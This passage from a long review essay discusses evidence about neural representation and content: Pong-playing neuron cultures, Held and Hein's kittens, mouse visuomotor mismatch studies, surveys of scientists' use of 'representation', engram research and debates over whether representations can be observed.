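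The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the method predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the final session. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet of Bayesian inference in such cultures. However, Isomura and colleagues estimated the "observed" strengths by fitting the same network model to later responses instead of measuring the connections themselves, so the prediction of the responses is the more independent test.

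Isomura and colleagues also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable. In their model, this corresponds to a prior belief that the sources are usually on (a probability of 0.8) or usually off (0.2), when the true probability is 0.5. Both drugs impaired learning, as both false priors did in simulations. This result fits the theory, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn best at their normal level of excitability.

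It is harder to say whether the cultures pass the commentary's test for having a model. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they rely on prediction. But since their cost function and free energy are mathematically equivalent, someone could make the same predictions by assuming only that activity and connections change to reduce a common cost. The idea of inference helped them find the right learning rule, but that doesn't mean the rule works only if the neurons are inferring something.

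In this experiment, the cultures couldn't affect their own stimulation. Isomura and colleagues varied how thoroughly the input sources were mixed and how excitable the neurons were, but not any history of action. Neurons can therefore come to track hidden causes without acting on them. Ramstead and colleagues can say either that the cultures acquired content, so a history of action isn't necessary for it, or that tracking a hidden cause isn't enough for content.

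### Cultures that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, gave cultures of mouse or human cortical neurons some control over their input by connecting them to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cultures at places and rates that indicated the ball's position. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

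When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free-energy principle that neurons should change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. If so, the cultures should learn to hit the ball without any reward in the ordinary sense.

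They compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions:

| Group | Sessions | Average rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Increased |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Increased |
| Dishes without cells | 80 | No significant increase |
| Neurons that moved the paddle but received no information about the game | 42 | No significant increase |
| Simulated play driven by random noise | 38 | No significant increase |

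The human cultures started out worse than the dishes without cells, which exaggerates their improvement, but in the last fifteen minutes both kinds of culture outperformed all the controls.

In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues changed the consequences of hits and misses. One group received the usual stimulation. A second received silence instead, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. In a third group, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the group with the usual stimulation improved significantly during sessions. Its performance didn't change significantly over three days of testing, so the cultures showed little sign of retaining what they had learned.

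This experiment does vary the effects of a system's actions, and it shows that information about the ball isn't enough for learning. But it doesn't show that predictability drives the learning, because the stimulation after a hit also differed from the stimulation after a miss in frequency, duration and pattern. Physiologists have long used bursts of 100 pulses per second to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might have strengthened whichever connections had just produced the hit. A useful control would give some cultures the burst after misses and the unpredictable stimulation after hits.

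Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity, roughly how varied and unpredictable it is, as a stand-in for surprise. As they expected, entropy rose after the unpredictable stimulation. But after adjusting for the amount of activity, they found that it was even higher after silence, and the cultures that received silence did not improve significantly. They caution that the entropy of a culture's activity needn't match the unpredictability of its input. That is reasonable, but it also makes the measure weaker evidence that the cultures were learning to avoid surprise.

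The comparison also lacks a group that received a replay of another culture's stimulation, so we can't tell whether the neurons had to control the game or only needed that sequence of pulses. In a replay group, the pulses would have no regular relation to the culture's own activity just before them. If those cultures still changed in the same way, the change would not require control of the game.

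Most of the public dispute has been about the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues use it to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other scientists objected that most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, for which the experiment gives no evidence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their term, and they called for the field to agree on its vocabulary. The critics have the better case about the title, because few readers would guess the technical meaning. A simple robot that adjusts to its sensor readings would also seem to meet the definition.

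*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* argues that the cultures show signs of consciousness because they integrate information, as one version of integrated information theory requires. The argument depends entirely on that theory, which is disputed. *Playing Brains* considers the ethical questions that would follow if such systems were sentient. Neither issue settles whether the cultures represent the ball, since content and feeling might each occur without the other.

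### Kittens that saw the same things but moved differently

In a famous 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein used the control that the Pong experiment lacked. They raised ten pairs of kittens with almost no visual experience apart from three hours a day in a striped cylinder. One kitten in each pair could walk around a central post, and a system of bars transmitted its movements to a small gondola carrying the other. Both kittens saw much the same changing scene, but only one produced the changes by walking.

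The active kittens soon learned to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface and to blink at approaching objects, but the passive kittens didn't. On a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, the active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often. The passive kittens' pupils still reacted to light, and their eyes still followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in the light, they passed the tests too.

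Held and Hein varied the history of action while keeping visual input roughly the same, which is the comparison needed to answer the question. However, the experiment was small, and the passive kittens could still move their eyes and, to some extent, their heads. They may also have learned to ignore a scene that changed regardless of what they did. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens also learned to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff when they were held still but had moving toy cars to watch. This suggests that walking may have mattered partly because it gave the kittens a reason to look.

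### Mice raised with and without control over what they saw

Held and Hein could observe only behaviour. In *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, Attinger (2017) used a similar design to study how such experience changes the brain. He published this work the same year with Bo Wang and Georg Keller. They kept mice in the dark except for sessions in a virtual tunnel, where each mouse ran on a ball with its head held in place. For one group, the walls moved past as fast as the mouse ran. The other group saw replays of the movement the first group had produced, so what they saw was related only randomly to their own running.

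The researchers then let each mouse's running move the tunnel walls, but occasionally stopped the walls briefly while the mouse was still running. In mice that had grown up with normal coupling, this mismatch excited some neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex. Predictive processing explains the response as a prediction error, because the mouse's running leads its brain to expect movement that doesn't occur. According to Widmer and colleagues (2022), mice raised without the coupling lack these responses and develop them only after first experiencing normal coupling.

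Widmer and colleagues later showed that the change depends on learning within the visual cortex. In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, they removed NMDA receptors from part of the visual cortex before the mice first saw anything. The neurons then responded less to both mismatches and ordinary visual stimuli, and the mice were worse at learning a task that required them to guide their movements by sight. Removing the receptors later in life did not impair this learning.

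Mice normally start to see and to control what they see at about the same time. *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex* separated the two by raising 16 mice in darkness until they were 40 days old, then letting them see before their movements controlled what they saw in the normal way. The two kinds of first experience had different effects on the activity of genes associated with learning, so seeing and controlling what one sees may change the cortex in partly different ways.

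The range of an animal's actions also seems to matter. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* compared normally raised mice with mice whose only visual experience came from a virtual tunnel, where running always moved the scene forwards or backwards at the same rate. Running amplified the response to a moving scene in the normally raised mice, but not in the mice that knew only the tunnel. The proposed explanation is that these mice had learned the simple rule so well that their brains largely cancelled its effects. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of action, because the two groups also differed in what they saw.

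### Whether mismatch responses are prediction errors

Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, proposed a simpler explanation. They showed mice drifting stripes that sometimes stopped unexpectedly. Running had no effect on the stripes, yet many neurons responded strongly when the stripes stopped, and more strongly if the mouse was running. The responses were largest when the stripes had a neuron's preferred orientation, and the neurons that responded were more likely to prefer slow movement. On this view, a neuron that prefers slow or stationary stripes fires when the stripes stop, and running increases its response, so the neuron doesn't need to compare the scene with a prediction.

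Part of the disagreement concerns which conditions to compare:

| Condition | Does running control the scene? | Is the mouse running when the scene stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, running | Yes | Yes |
| Open loop, running | No | Yes |
| Open loop, stationary | No | No |

Earlier studies had identified mismatch responses by comparing running mice in a closed loop with stationary mice in an open loop. These conditions differ in both running and coupling, so an effect of running alone could be mistaken for an effect of coupling.

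In *Locomotion-induced gain of visual responses cannot explain visuomotor mismatch responses* (2023), Vasilevskaya, Widmer and colleagues objected that Muzzu and Saleem hadn't directly compared the responses they recorded with mismatch responses. They made that comparison in existing recordings and found much stronger responses when running had controlled the scene. The difference depended on the animals' experience of this coupling. They accept that feature selectivity may contribute. In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), Muzzu and Saleem replied that the new results reinforced many of their findings and that mismatch selectivity needs a new definition.

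Comparing running mice in closed and open loops is the better test, because it changes only whether running controls the scene. Muzzu and Saleem showed that earlier work had attributed too much to prediction. But selectivity for slow movement doesn't by itself explain why coupling strengthens the response, or why the effect depends on how a mouse grew up. To explain these results without prediction errors, they would have to show that uncoupled experience changes the neurons' visual preferences, or how running affects the neurons, in a way that would produce them.

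Recent work has done more to extend the findings than to settle this dispute. Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, recorded mismatch responses from the scalp of people moving in virtual reality. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* reports that neurons in the auditory cortex respond when a sound stops matching the speed of running, and respond more if the visual scene stops matching at the same time. Both experiments break a coupling the subjects already know, so they test its present effects but not how a different history would have changed those effects.

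In a 2025 simulation, *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, a network modelled on the layers of the cortex developed errors like those in mice by learning to predict its own input. This makes the prediction account more plausible but does not rule out the alternative.

*Distinct population dimensions separate sensory adaptation and expectation-related signals in visual cortex* (Kim, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in experiments where a rare image interrupts a series of repeated ones. Neurons may respond strongly to the rare image because it violates an expectation or because they have adapted to the repeated ones. Kim and colleagues found that the two effects produce separable patterns across many neurons. Suppressing input from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area, changed the pattern related to expectation. They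 varied only what the mice saw, but the same kind of analysis might help separate prediction from feature selectivity in running mice.

### Acquiring a correlation and acquiring a content

The experiments on kittens and mice give the best evidence that a history of action shapes what neural states track, because the animals in each comparison saw much the same things. But the correlations in their experience still differed. For example, running went with a moving scene only for the mice in the coupled group. A brain that just recorded which of its signals occur together would also develop differently in the two groups. The results therefore show that animals learn a correlation between movement and vision by moving, which is a weaker claim than that moving gives their neural states meaning.

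A theorist who thinks that past success fixes content would want a real counterpart to the two pond cells, which are physically alike but have ancestors that benefited from different substances. Researchers could try to create one with the Pong cultures by adding a second set of electrodes to signal the position of a target that always moves with the ball. In one laboratory, the program would give feedback according to whether the paddle meets the ball, and in another according to whether it meets the target. As long as the ball and target move together, the cultures in both laboratories would receive identical stimulation and could end up in the same physical state, so no recording could show that one represents the ball and the other the target.

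The experimenters could instead let the ball and target separate occasionally during training. If each culture came to follow whichever determined its feedback, this would be good evidence that feedback explains what the culture's states track. But the cultures would also differ in their present connections and correlations, and a deflationist could explain their behaviour by those differences alone.

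## What neuroscientists mean by representation and what would show it

A theory of content has to fit the way scientists use representations in their explanations. Philosophers usually test this against a few famous cases, such as edge-sensitive cells and place cells, or against their own sense of what a neuroscientist would say. A few researchers have asked neuroscientists directly.

### What scientists say about a brain area that responds to faces

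The largest such study, *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023), recruited participants through online advertisements and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, Favela and Machery analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

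Participants rated descriptions of brain activity instead of giving definitions, because people often use a word differently from how they define it. They read about experiments in which volunteers looked at pictures while researchers recorded from the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. They then rated six descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions treat the activity as having meaning (it represents the faces, is about them, or identifies them). Two are causal (it responds to the faces or processes them). The sixth is that it carries information about them.

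The survey contained four studies:

| Study | What differed between groups | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the recording came from one neuron or the whole area | No difference found |
| 2 | Whether the area responded only to faces or to houses too | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no significant difference for neuroscientists |
| 3 | Whether participants also learned that the area belongs to a wider network | No difference found |
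| 4 | Nothing; everyone read that a face area had once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to accept the causal descriptions and the description about information. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was near the midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers also clustered there, rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. Yet a very large majority in each discipline answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?"

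Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused, and they use both words in a special sense. In a podcast discussion (Middlebrooks 2025, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*), Machery explains that a concept is unclear if applying it commits people to very little. Scientists who call something a representation don't seem to commit themselves to its size, its function or exactly how it depends on the stimulus. A concept is confused if people use one word for two different things. Machery thinks neuroscientists use "representation" both for natural signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire, and for things like maps, which can misrepresent a city.

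The charge that the concept is unclear depends on how we read the neutral answers. Participants knew little more than that an area becomes active when people see faces, and someone with a clear and demanding concept of representation could reasonably decline to apply it on that evidence. Study 3 added information about function, which should have helped, but most neuroscientists already know that the face area belongs to a network, so they may have learned little from the extra diagrams. In Study 2, the difference for neuroscientists missed even the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.059), but so narrowly that the result is only weak evidence that specificity doesn't matter to them.

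The charge of confusion is harder to sustain. In the comments on *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"* (2024), a reader suggested that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before they say it has made a mistake. The reply concedes that the data can't exclude this, but adds that the face area's role is well known and doesn't seem to include responding to houses. Participants were also reluctant to say that the brain had failed in other ways, such as in how it processed the house, which suggests a general caution about attributing errors to the brain. A single response to a house could also be noise.

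Philosophers want a theory of content to fit scientific usage and to explain error. If neuroscientists really do avoid talk of misrepresentation, these two demands conflict, because a theory that fits scientific usage would not need to explain error. Ramstead and colleagues, who leave misrepresentation as an outstanding issue, might welcome this. But a concept that doesn't distinguish representations from natural signs also applies to smoke, tree rings and suntans.

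The nearly unanimous "yes" is also less informative than it looks. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to treat the wide use of a word as a doctrine when nobody is sure what theoretical commitments come with the word. Inman Harvey, a longtime critic of talk of representations, points out that some people think representations explain cognition, while others think a theory of cognition has to explain representations. Both groups would answer yes, so the answer doesn't show which view a person holds.

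### What authors say about their own papers

In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) reports an earlier survey of researchers who had used the word "representation" in print. He searched for papers from 2010 to 2015 that studied place cells or used multivariate pattern analysis, in which a computer learns to tell from a brain scan what a person was seeing or doing. He emailed 266 corresponding authors to ask how they intuitively defined representation, whether and how one can measure it, and at what level of the brain to look for it. He received 102 sets of answers.

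There were about as many definitions as replies, but all except one mentioned both something neural and something in the environment. Some respondents said that the neural activity points to a feature of the world, and others said that it carries information about the feature, encodes it, or maps or mirrors it. Vilarroya thinks most of them could accept a minimal definition, on which a representation is a pattern of neural activity that stands for an environmental feature in the brain's internal workings. *Representational formats of human memory traces*, a later review, adopts this definition. But agreement on the definition settles little, because philosophers want an explanation of the "stands for" relation itself.

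Nearly all the authors said that representations could occur at any level, from single cells to large networks. This matches the first of Favela and Machery's studies but suggests a kinder interpretation, because these authors had considered the question and thought the right level depends on what the brain is representing.

Vilarroya also used the replies and the wider literature to reconstruct seven conditions that scientists seem to place on representations:

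- **The neural pattern** has to be built from basic features, such as the rate and timing of spikes, according to some set of rules. It has to be able to do its job when the thing it stands for is absent. Researchers also need a sound account of how their measurements relate to the underlying activity.
- **The thing represented** has to be measurable, identifiable independently of the brain activity, and meaningful to the organism.
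- **The correlation** between the two has to be reliable across occasions and methods.

The requirement of meaning excludes some accidental correlations. If a researcher found cells that respond only to things weighing less than 125 grams, Vilarroya would not yet say that the cells represent this category. The researcher would need independent evidence, such as the animal's behavior, that the category matters to the animal.

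Brain scans provide good evidence for some of the conditions but poor evidence for others. Pattern analysis has explicit rules for building patterns, and researchers have decoded imagined movements from patterns that overlap with those for real movements, so similar brain activity occurs even without the movement. But scanners measure the oxygen in blood, and each point in the image pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. A computer may therefore tell faces from houses by differences that the brain never uses.

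These conditions are more demanding than the answers Favela and Machery received suggest, though they are partly Vilarroya's reconstruction. He also contacted only authors who already used "representation" in the sense of standing for something, so he was unlikely to hear from scientists who avoid the word.

### Whether to reform, drop or tolerate the word

Favela and Machery consider whether scientists should make an imprecise concept more precise, stop using it, or accept the imprecision. In the podcast, Favela says he would prefer to get rid of the word. Machery has come to doubt that philosophers can reform scientific concepts from outside, because scientists ignore the proposals or soon change them. Both now take accepting the imprecision more seriously than they did at first. Biologists from different fields can talk to one another about genes partly because the word "gene" is loose,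 and "representation" may help neuroscientists and psychologists in the same way.

John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this gives up too much. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls it a sad fate for such a deep and important concept. He thinks people use representations to deliberate, imagine a fictional world or think about black holes. Brain injury and disease can selectively destroy these abilities. He argues elsewhere that most intelligent behaviour happens without representations, since an arctic fox can survive without wondering what ice is. Neuroscientists later gave the same name to activity that correlates with a stimulus, but he thinks such activity has nothing to do with representation in his sense. He would accept separate terms for the two.

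The philosopher Rosa Cao is more tolerant. She thinks neuroscientists may keep the word "representation" for states that have little to do with thought, as long as nobody claims to have explained thinking by switching from one sense of the word to the other. She also doubts that the survey covered the cases in which scientists use the word confidently. Egan shares the worry about false progress. She is concerned that philosophers and others might conclude, from the way neuroscientists talk, that science has gone a long way towards explaining consciousness or rational decisions.

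*Representation crisis* (2024), a commentary that denies that neural processes are computational, makes a similar distinction, but between neural processes and the whole person. It attributes mental representations to the person, who develops them over a lifetime under the influence of society and culture.

The survey also bears on Egan's view that content is a gloss. Machery says that neuroscientists distinguish causal from representational terms and don't use one as a way of talking about the other. Participants rated "represents" and "responds to" differently, which counts against a crude deflationism that treats them as synonyms. Egan doesn't claim that they are. She holds that people attribute content for a purpose, such as explaining how someone recognises a friend. The participants had no such purpose, so she could expect them to hesitate. A realist could expect the same hesitation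 because the participants had too little evidence.

*Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, by Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, defends imprecision differently, arguing that the ambiguity is unavoidable for now, whether or not it also helps scientists communicate. Neuroscientists want the concept to help explain how nervous systems produce capacities such as perception and memory, but nobody yet knows what form these explanations will take. They may involve single cells, networks or processes that unfold over time, so defining the concept precisely now would mean guessing which form is right.

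Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa use cells in the retina to illustrate how the aim of explanation guides what scientists call a representation. These cells respond to both light and pressure, which is why people see spots of light when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light has a recognised role in seeing.

This is a good reason not to impose a definition too early. However, a reader of their summary asked how scientists will recognise success if they don't yet know what a successful explanation looks like. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa can answer that researchers would recognise a better account of vision by what it lets them predict and control. That answer works for the mechanism, but less clearly for content, since Egan and her critics could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether a cell means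 "edge".

No survey could settle that disagreement. Surveys can show how scientists apply a word, whether disciplines differ, and which features of a case make scientists more willing to use it, but not whether the word refers to anything in the brain. A survey of eighteenth-century chemists would have found wide agreement that burning releases phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Conversely, a muddled concept can refer to something real, as "gene" did before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

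### Testing a face area

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists and philosophers, try to say more exactly what neuroscientists should mean by "representation". The work appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, cites it as an example of explaining a state's representational role by the information it carries.

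Mace also lists the tests researchers commonly use. The pattern of activity should correlate strongly with whatever they take it to be about. Blocking the pattern should impair the relevant behaviour, and recreating it should produce that behaviour. The hypothesis should fit everything else known about the pattern and the capacity. She adds that for some kinds of representation, the pattern should persist.

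The face area from the survey does well on the first test. Its neurons respond selectively to faces, and they respond similarly, though not identically, to different views of the same face. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through this area in a patient with implanted electrodes, and he reported that the face of the person in front of him turned into someone else's. This shows that disturbing the area disturbs the perception of faces. It only partly passes the test of recreating a pattern, because the current distorted a face already in view and didn't make the patient see a particular absent face.

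Favela and Machery gave their participants evidence of the first kind, and gave some of them a little of the fourth, but told them nothing about interventions. By Mace's standards, it was therefore sensible to answer "neither agree nor disagree."

### Whether a causal mediator would explain as much

If the face area passed every test, we would know that faces cause a pattern of activity and that the pattern causes people to recognise faces. John Krakauer and William Ramsey object that this makes the pattern a causal mediator, a link between a stimulus and a response, and that calling it a representation adds nothing. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate how much positing representations helps scientists explain and predict. Someone who regards the face area as a mediator will also predict that damage to it impairs recognition.

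Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations use the state. For example, someone can close their eyes and judge which of two absent friends has the longer nose. If the brain does this by producing and comparing two patterns like those the friends' faces normally cause, the activity does more than pass a signal from a face to a response. Vilarroya has a similar motive for requiring that a pattern work in the absence of what it stands for.

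The higher standard would exclude the suntan and many simple detectors, so it meets part of Ramsey's job description challenge. It picks out a more interesting class of mechanisms, but Egan could still treat their content as a gloss. In a discussion of her own work, Mace accepts that causal organisation provides much of the explanation. In her view, talk of representation lets researchers connect that organisation to things outside the system.

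### Inferring states that nobody has recorded

Kenneth Aizawa thinks Pohl and colleagues overlook another source of evidence. Scientists often infer an unobserved state because it would best explain what they observe, and he argues that they can justify positing neural representations the same way, without first finding activity that varies with a stimulus.

In the 1940s, Edward Tolman let rats learn a route to food and then blocked it. When he offered them several new paths, they took the shortest, which suggested that they had an internal map and not just a memory of which turns to make. That inference gave researchers a reason to look for something like place cells, which they did not discover until the 1970s.

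Behavior supports a claim about representation only as far as the experiment rules out other explanations. A rat that heads for a visible landmark near the food would choose the shortest path, as would a rat with a map, so an experimenter has to remove such landmarks before concluding that the rat uses a map.

Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan object to the focus on single neurons. Much of the debate assumes that a neuron "encodes" information in its spikes and that this encoding is fundamental to representation. Burnston and Ryan propose that positing a representation means positing a latent structure, a hidden organisation that governs how the whole organism behaves. Such a structure could take many physical forms, and in some of them what any one neuron responds to would hardly matter.

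This fits active inference better than the older picture, since Ramstead and colleagues assign content to a system's internal states as a whole. It also fits memory, because a person can remember something for decades while the neurons involved mostly do other things. But if a latent structure can take almost any form, researchers need some other way to identify one.

### Looking for a memory in the brain

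Memory research shows how hard this is. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Learning produces this trace, which retains information about what happened, and the brain uses it to remember. Mace describes three groups of theories about what engrams are. One identifies them with molecules, such as certain kinds of RNA or chemical changes that affect which genes are active. Another identifies them with synapses, the connections between neurons, and the third with ensembles, groups of neurons that become active together.

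Suppose researchers train a mouse to fear a box and label the neurons that were active during training. Later they put the mouse in a different box and reactivate the labelled neurons, and the mouse freezes. Mace raises two problems with concluding that the researchers have found the memory.

One problem is deciding which neurons belong to an engram. If the researchers had labelled ten more neurons, they might have captured the same engram more accurately, or they might have picked out a different one. The limits of the method often determine where the boundary falls. This makes it hard for another laboratory to find the same engram with a different method, since nobody has said exactly what would count as the same engram.

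The other problem is that reactivating neurons also affects their synapses and the molecules inside them, so the mouse's behaviour doesn't show which of these carries the memory. Defining an ensemble more loosely, for example by the percentage of cells active in a region, makes it easier for other laboratories to identify but leaves out the details that would distinguish it from the other candidates.

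Mace says that these problems concern what we know, and suggests that they give us reason to be pragmatists about vehicles as well as contents. This would be a problem for Egan, who treats vehicles as real and only contents as matters of interpretation. Mace and Roskies have raised a related objection against her. However, not knowing which structure stores a memory doesn't show that there is no fact about it, and better tools might one day alter synapses without altering the rest.

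### Whether anyone has observed a representation

In 2018 Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that the long debate over whether to posit representations should end, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. On their view, a representation must have semantic content and an appropriate functional role, such as guiding behaviour. As examples, they cited cells in the retina that respond to particular features of a scene, cells in the motor cortex that fire before the hand moves in a particular direction, and cells in the prefrontal cortex that stay active while an animal has to remember a stimulus that has gone.

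Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, examines what "observe" could mean here. Researchers don't even observe neural activity when they use brain scans. They infer it from blood oxygen, after averaging many scans, subtracting one task's results from another's and running statistical tests. Drayson compares this to detecting rain from puddles, which may be excellent evidence of rain but don't let anyone see it.

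An electrode beside a single neuron does better, because it directly measures changes in voltage. Drayson grants that someone could call this observing neural activity. But not all neural activity represents something, and Thomson and Piccinini agree that researchers must also establish that a signal meets the criteria for a representation. Researchers can't see from the voltage whether the signal has semantic content. On Thomson and Piccinini's account, content depends partly on function, so researchers have to rely on a theory about what the cell is for.

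Thomson and Piccinini could reply that most scientific observation relies on some theory. A doctor, for example, needs training to see a fracture in an X-ray. That is true, but they wanted evidence that would bypass the dispute over theories of representation. An observation can't do that if it counts as observing a representation only when one of those theories is right.

Bence Nanay made a similar argument from manipulation in 2022. The philosopher Ian Hacking had held that if scientists can use an entity to produce effects elsewhere, they have good reason to believe it exists, even if their theories about it change. Nanay applied this to mental representations. Drayson answers that interpreting the manipulations again depends on theory. When researchers stimulate a group of cells and an animal's behaviour changes, they have good reason to believe in the cells and their causal powers, but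 they need a theory to conclude that they have manipulated a representation. She allows that such experiments may support representational theories over their rivals.

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin accepts that if maps or models are working parts of the brain's mechanisms, researchers should be able to observe their vehicles. He looks for these vehicles in the responses of single neurons, maps on the surface of the cortex, and activation spaces, which describe the joint activity of many neurons as a point in an abstract space. He concludes that none of these has the structure that a map-like representation needs. Those who want to explain the mind by mechanisms containing such representations must therefore give up either the mechanisms or the representations.

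Facchin's conclusion depends on applying the definition of structural similarity strictly. For example, a map on which one dot stands for both Paris and Rome fails the definition because its parts don't match places one to one. Yet Facchin also describes such faults as ways in which a similarity can get worse, and a traveller could still use the rest of that map. A realist might reply that the brain's maps are merely imperfect, but would then have to show that they keep enough structure to explain the animal's success.

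Facchin adds in a footnote that a representation is, strictly speaking, a relation between a vehicle and a target, so someone looking only at the brain could at best see the vehicle. This supports Drayson's conclusion, although Facchin expects the vehicles to be observable. Even a perfect recording of the brain's face area would not include the faces or any history connecting them to that area.

### What the word does for research

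Most of these arguments assume that "representation" is useful to science only if it picks out a real class of brain states. Richmond (2023) rejects this assumption in a commentary on Favela and Machery's study, which asked scientists to sort brain activity into representations and non-representations and found that the scientists weren't confident about doing so. But concepts have uses other than sorting. Researchers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and they would probably be puzzled if asked in a survey whether traffic is a fluid. Their answers would reveal little about what the concept contributes to their work.

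In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond proposes that representational notions help scientists construct and understand models of the brain's causal structure. The firing of place cells, for example, correlates with a rat's location but also with the direction in which it is about to turn. Activity in the face area correlates with many things besides faces. When scientists say that place cells represent location, they single out one relation among many, whether or not it is the strongest correlation. They can then ask how the brain might combine information about distance and direction to keep track of where the animal is. Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He thinks we can understand these explanations without deciding whether there is a property of being a representation, and he doesn't deny that there is one.

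In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta explains the benefit more specifically. The firing of a cell in the visual cortex has many causes, including light on the retina, signals from other neurons and ions moving through the cell's membrane. Someone who wants to know how an animal copes with its surroundings cares most about the distant cause, such as the edge of a step. A researcher who says that the cell represents an edge can skip the intermediate causes. Similarly, a biologist can explain a warbler's migration by the food at its destination and leave out the hormones that prompt it to take off.

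These accounts explain why scientists who are unsure what a representation is still find the word useful. They also fit Egan's view that a gloss serves the theorist's purposes. But a tool usually works for a reason. Fluid equations work for traffic partly because cars, like water, don't appear or vanish as they flow. A realist will ask why representational notions are so helpful in studying brains and less helpful in studying livers. Sprevak and Fallon report Eric Hochstein's argument that we can't show that representations are a useful scientific posit without also showing how natural ingredients could make them up. If he is right, Richmond can postpone the question of what representations are but can't avoid it.

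Richmond's view does suggest a better survey. Psychologists have compared the predictions and generalisations people make after reading that something has a function with those they make after reading how it works. Researchers could similarly give two groups of neuroscientists the same recordings, tell one group that the cells represent faces and the other that the cells respond to faces, and ask each which experiment to run next. If the first group more often proposed testing the cells while people imagine faces, for example, that would show that the word "represent" affects which experiments neuroscientists choose in a way that "respond" does not, even if neither group could define "represent".
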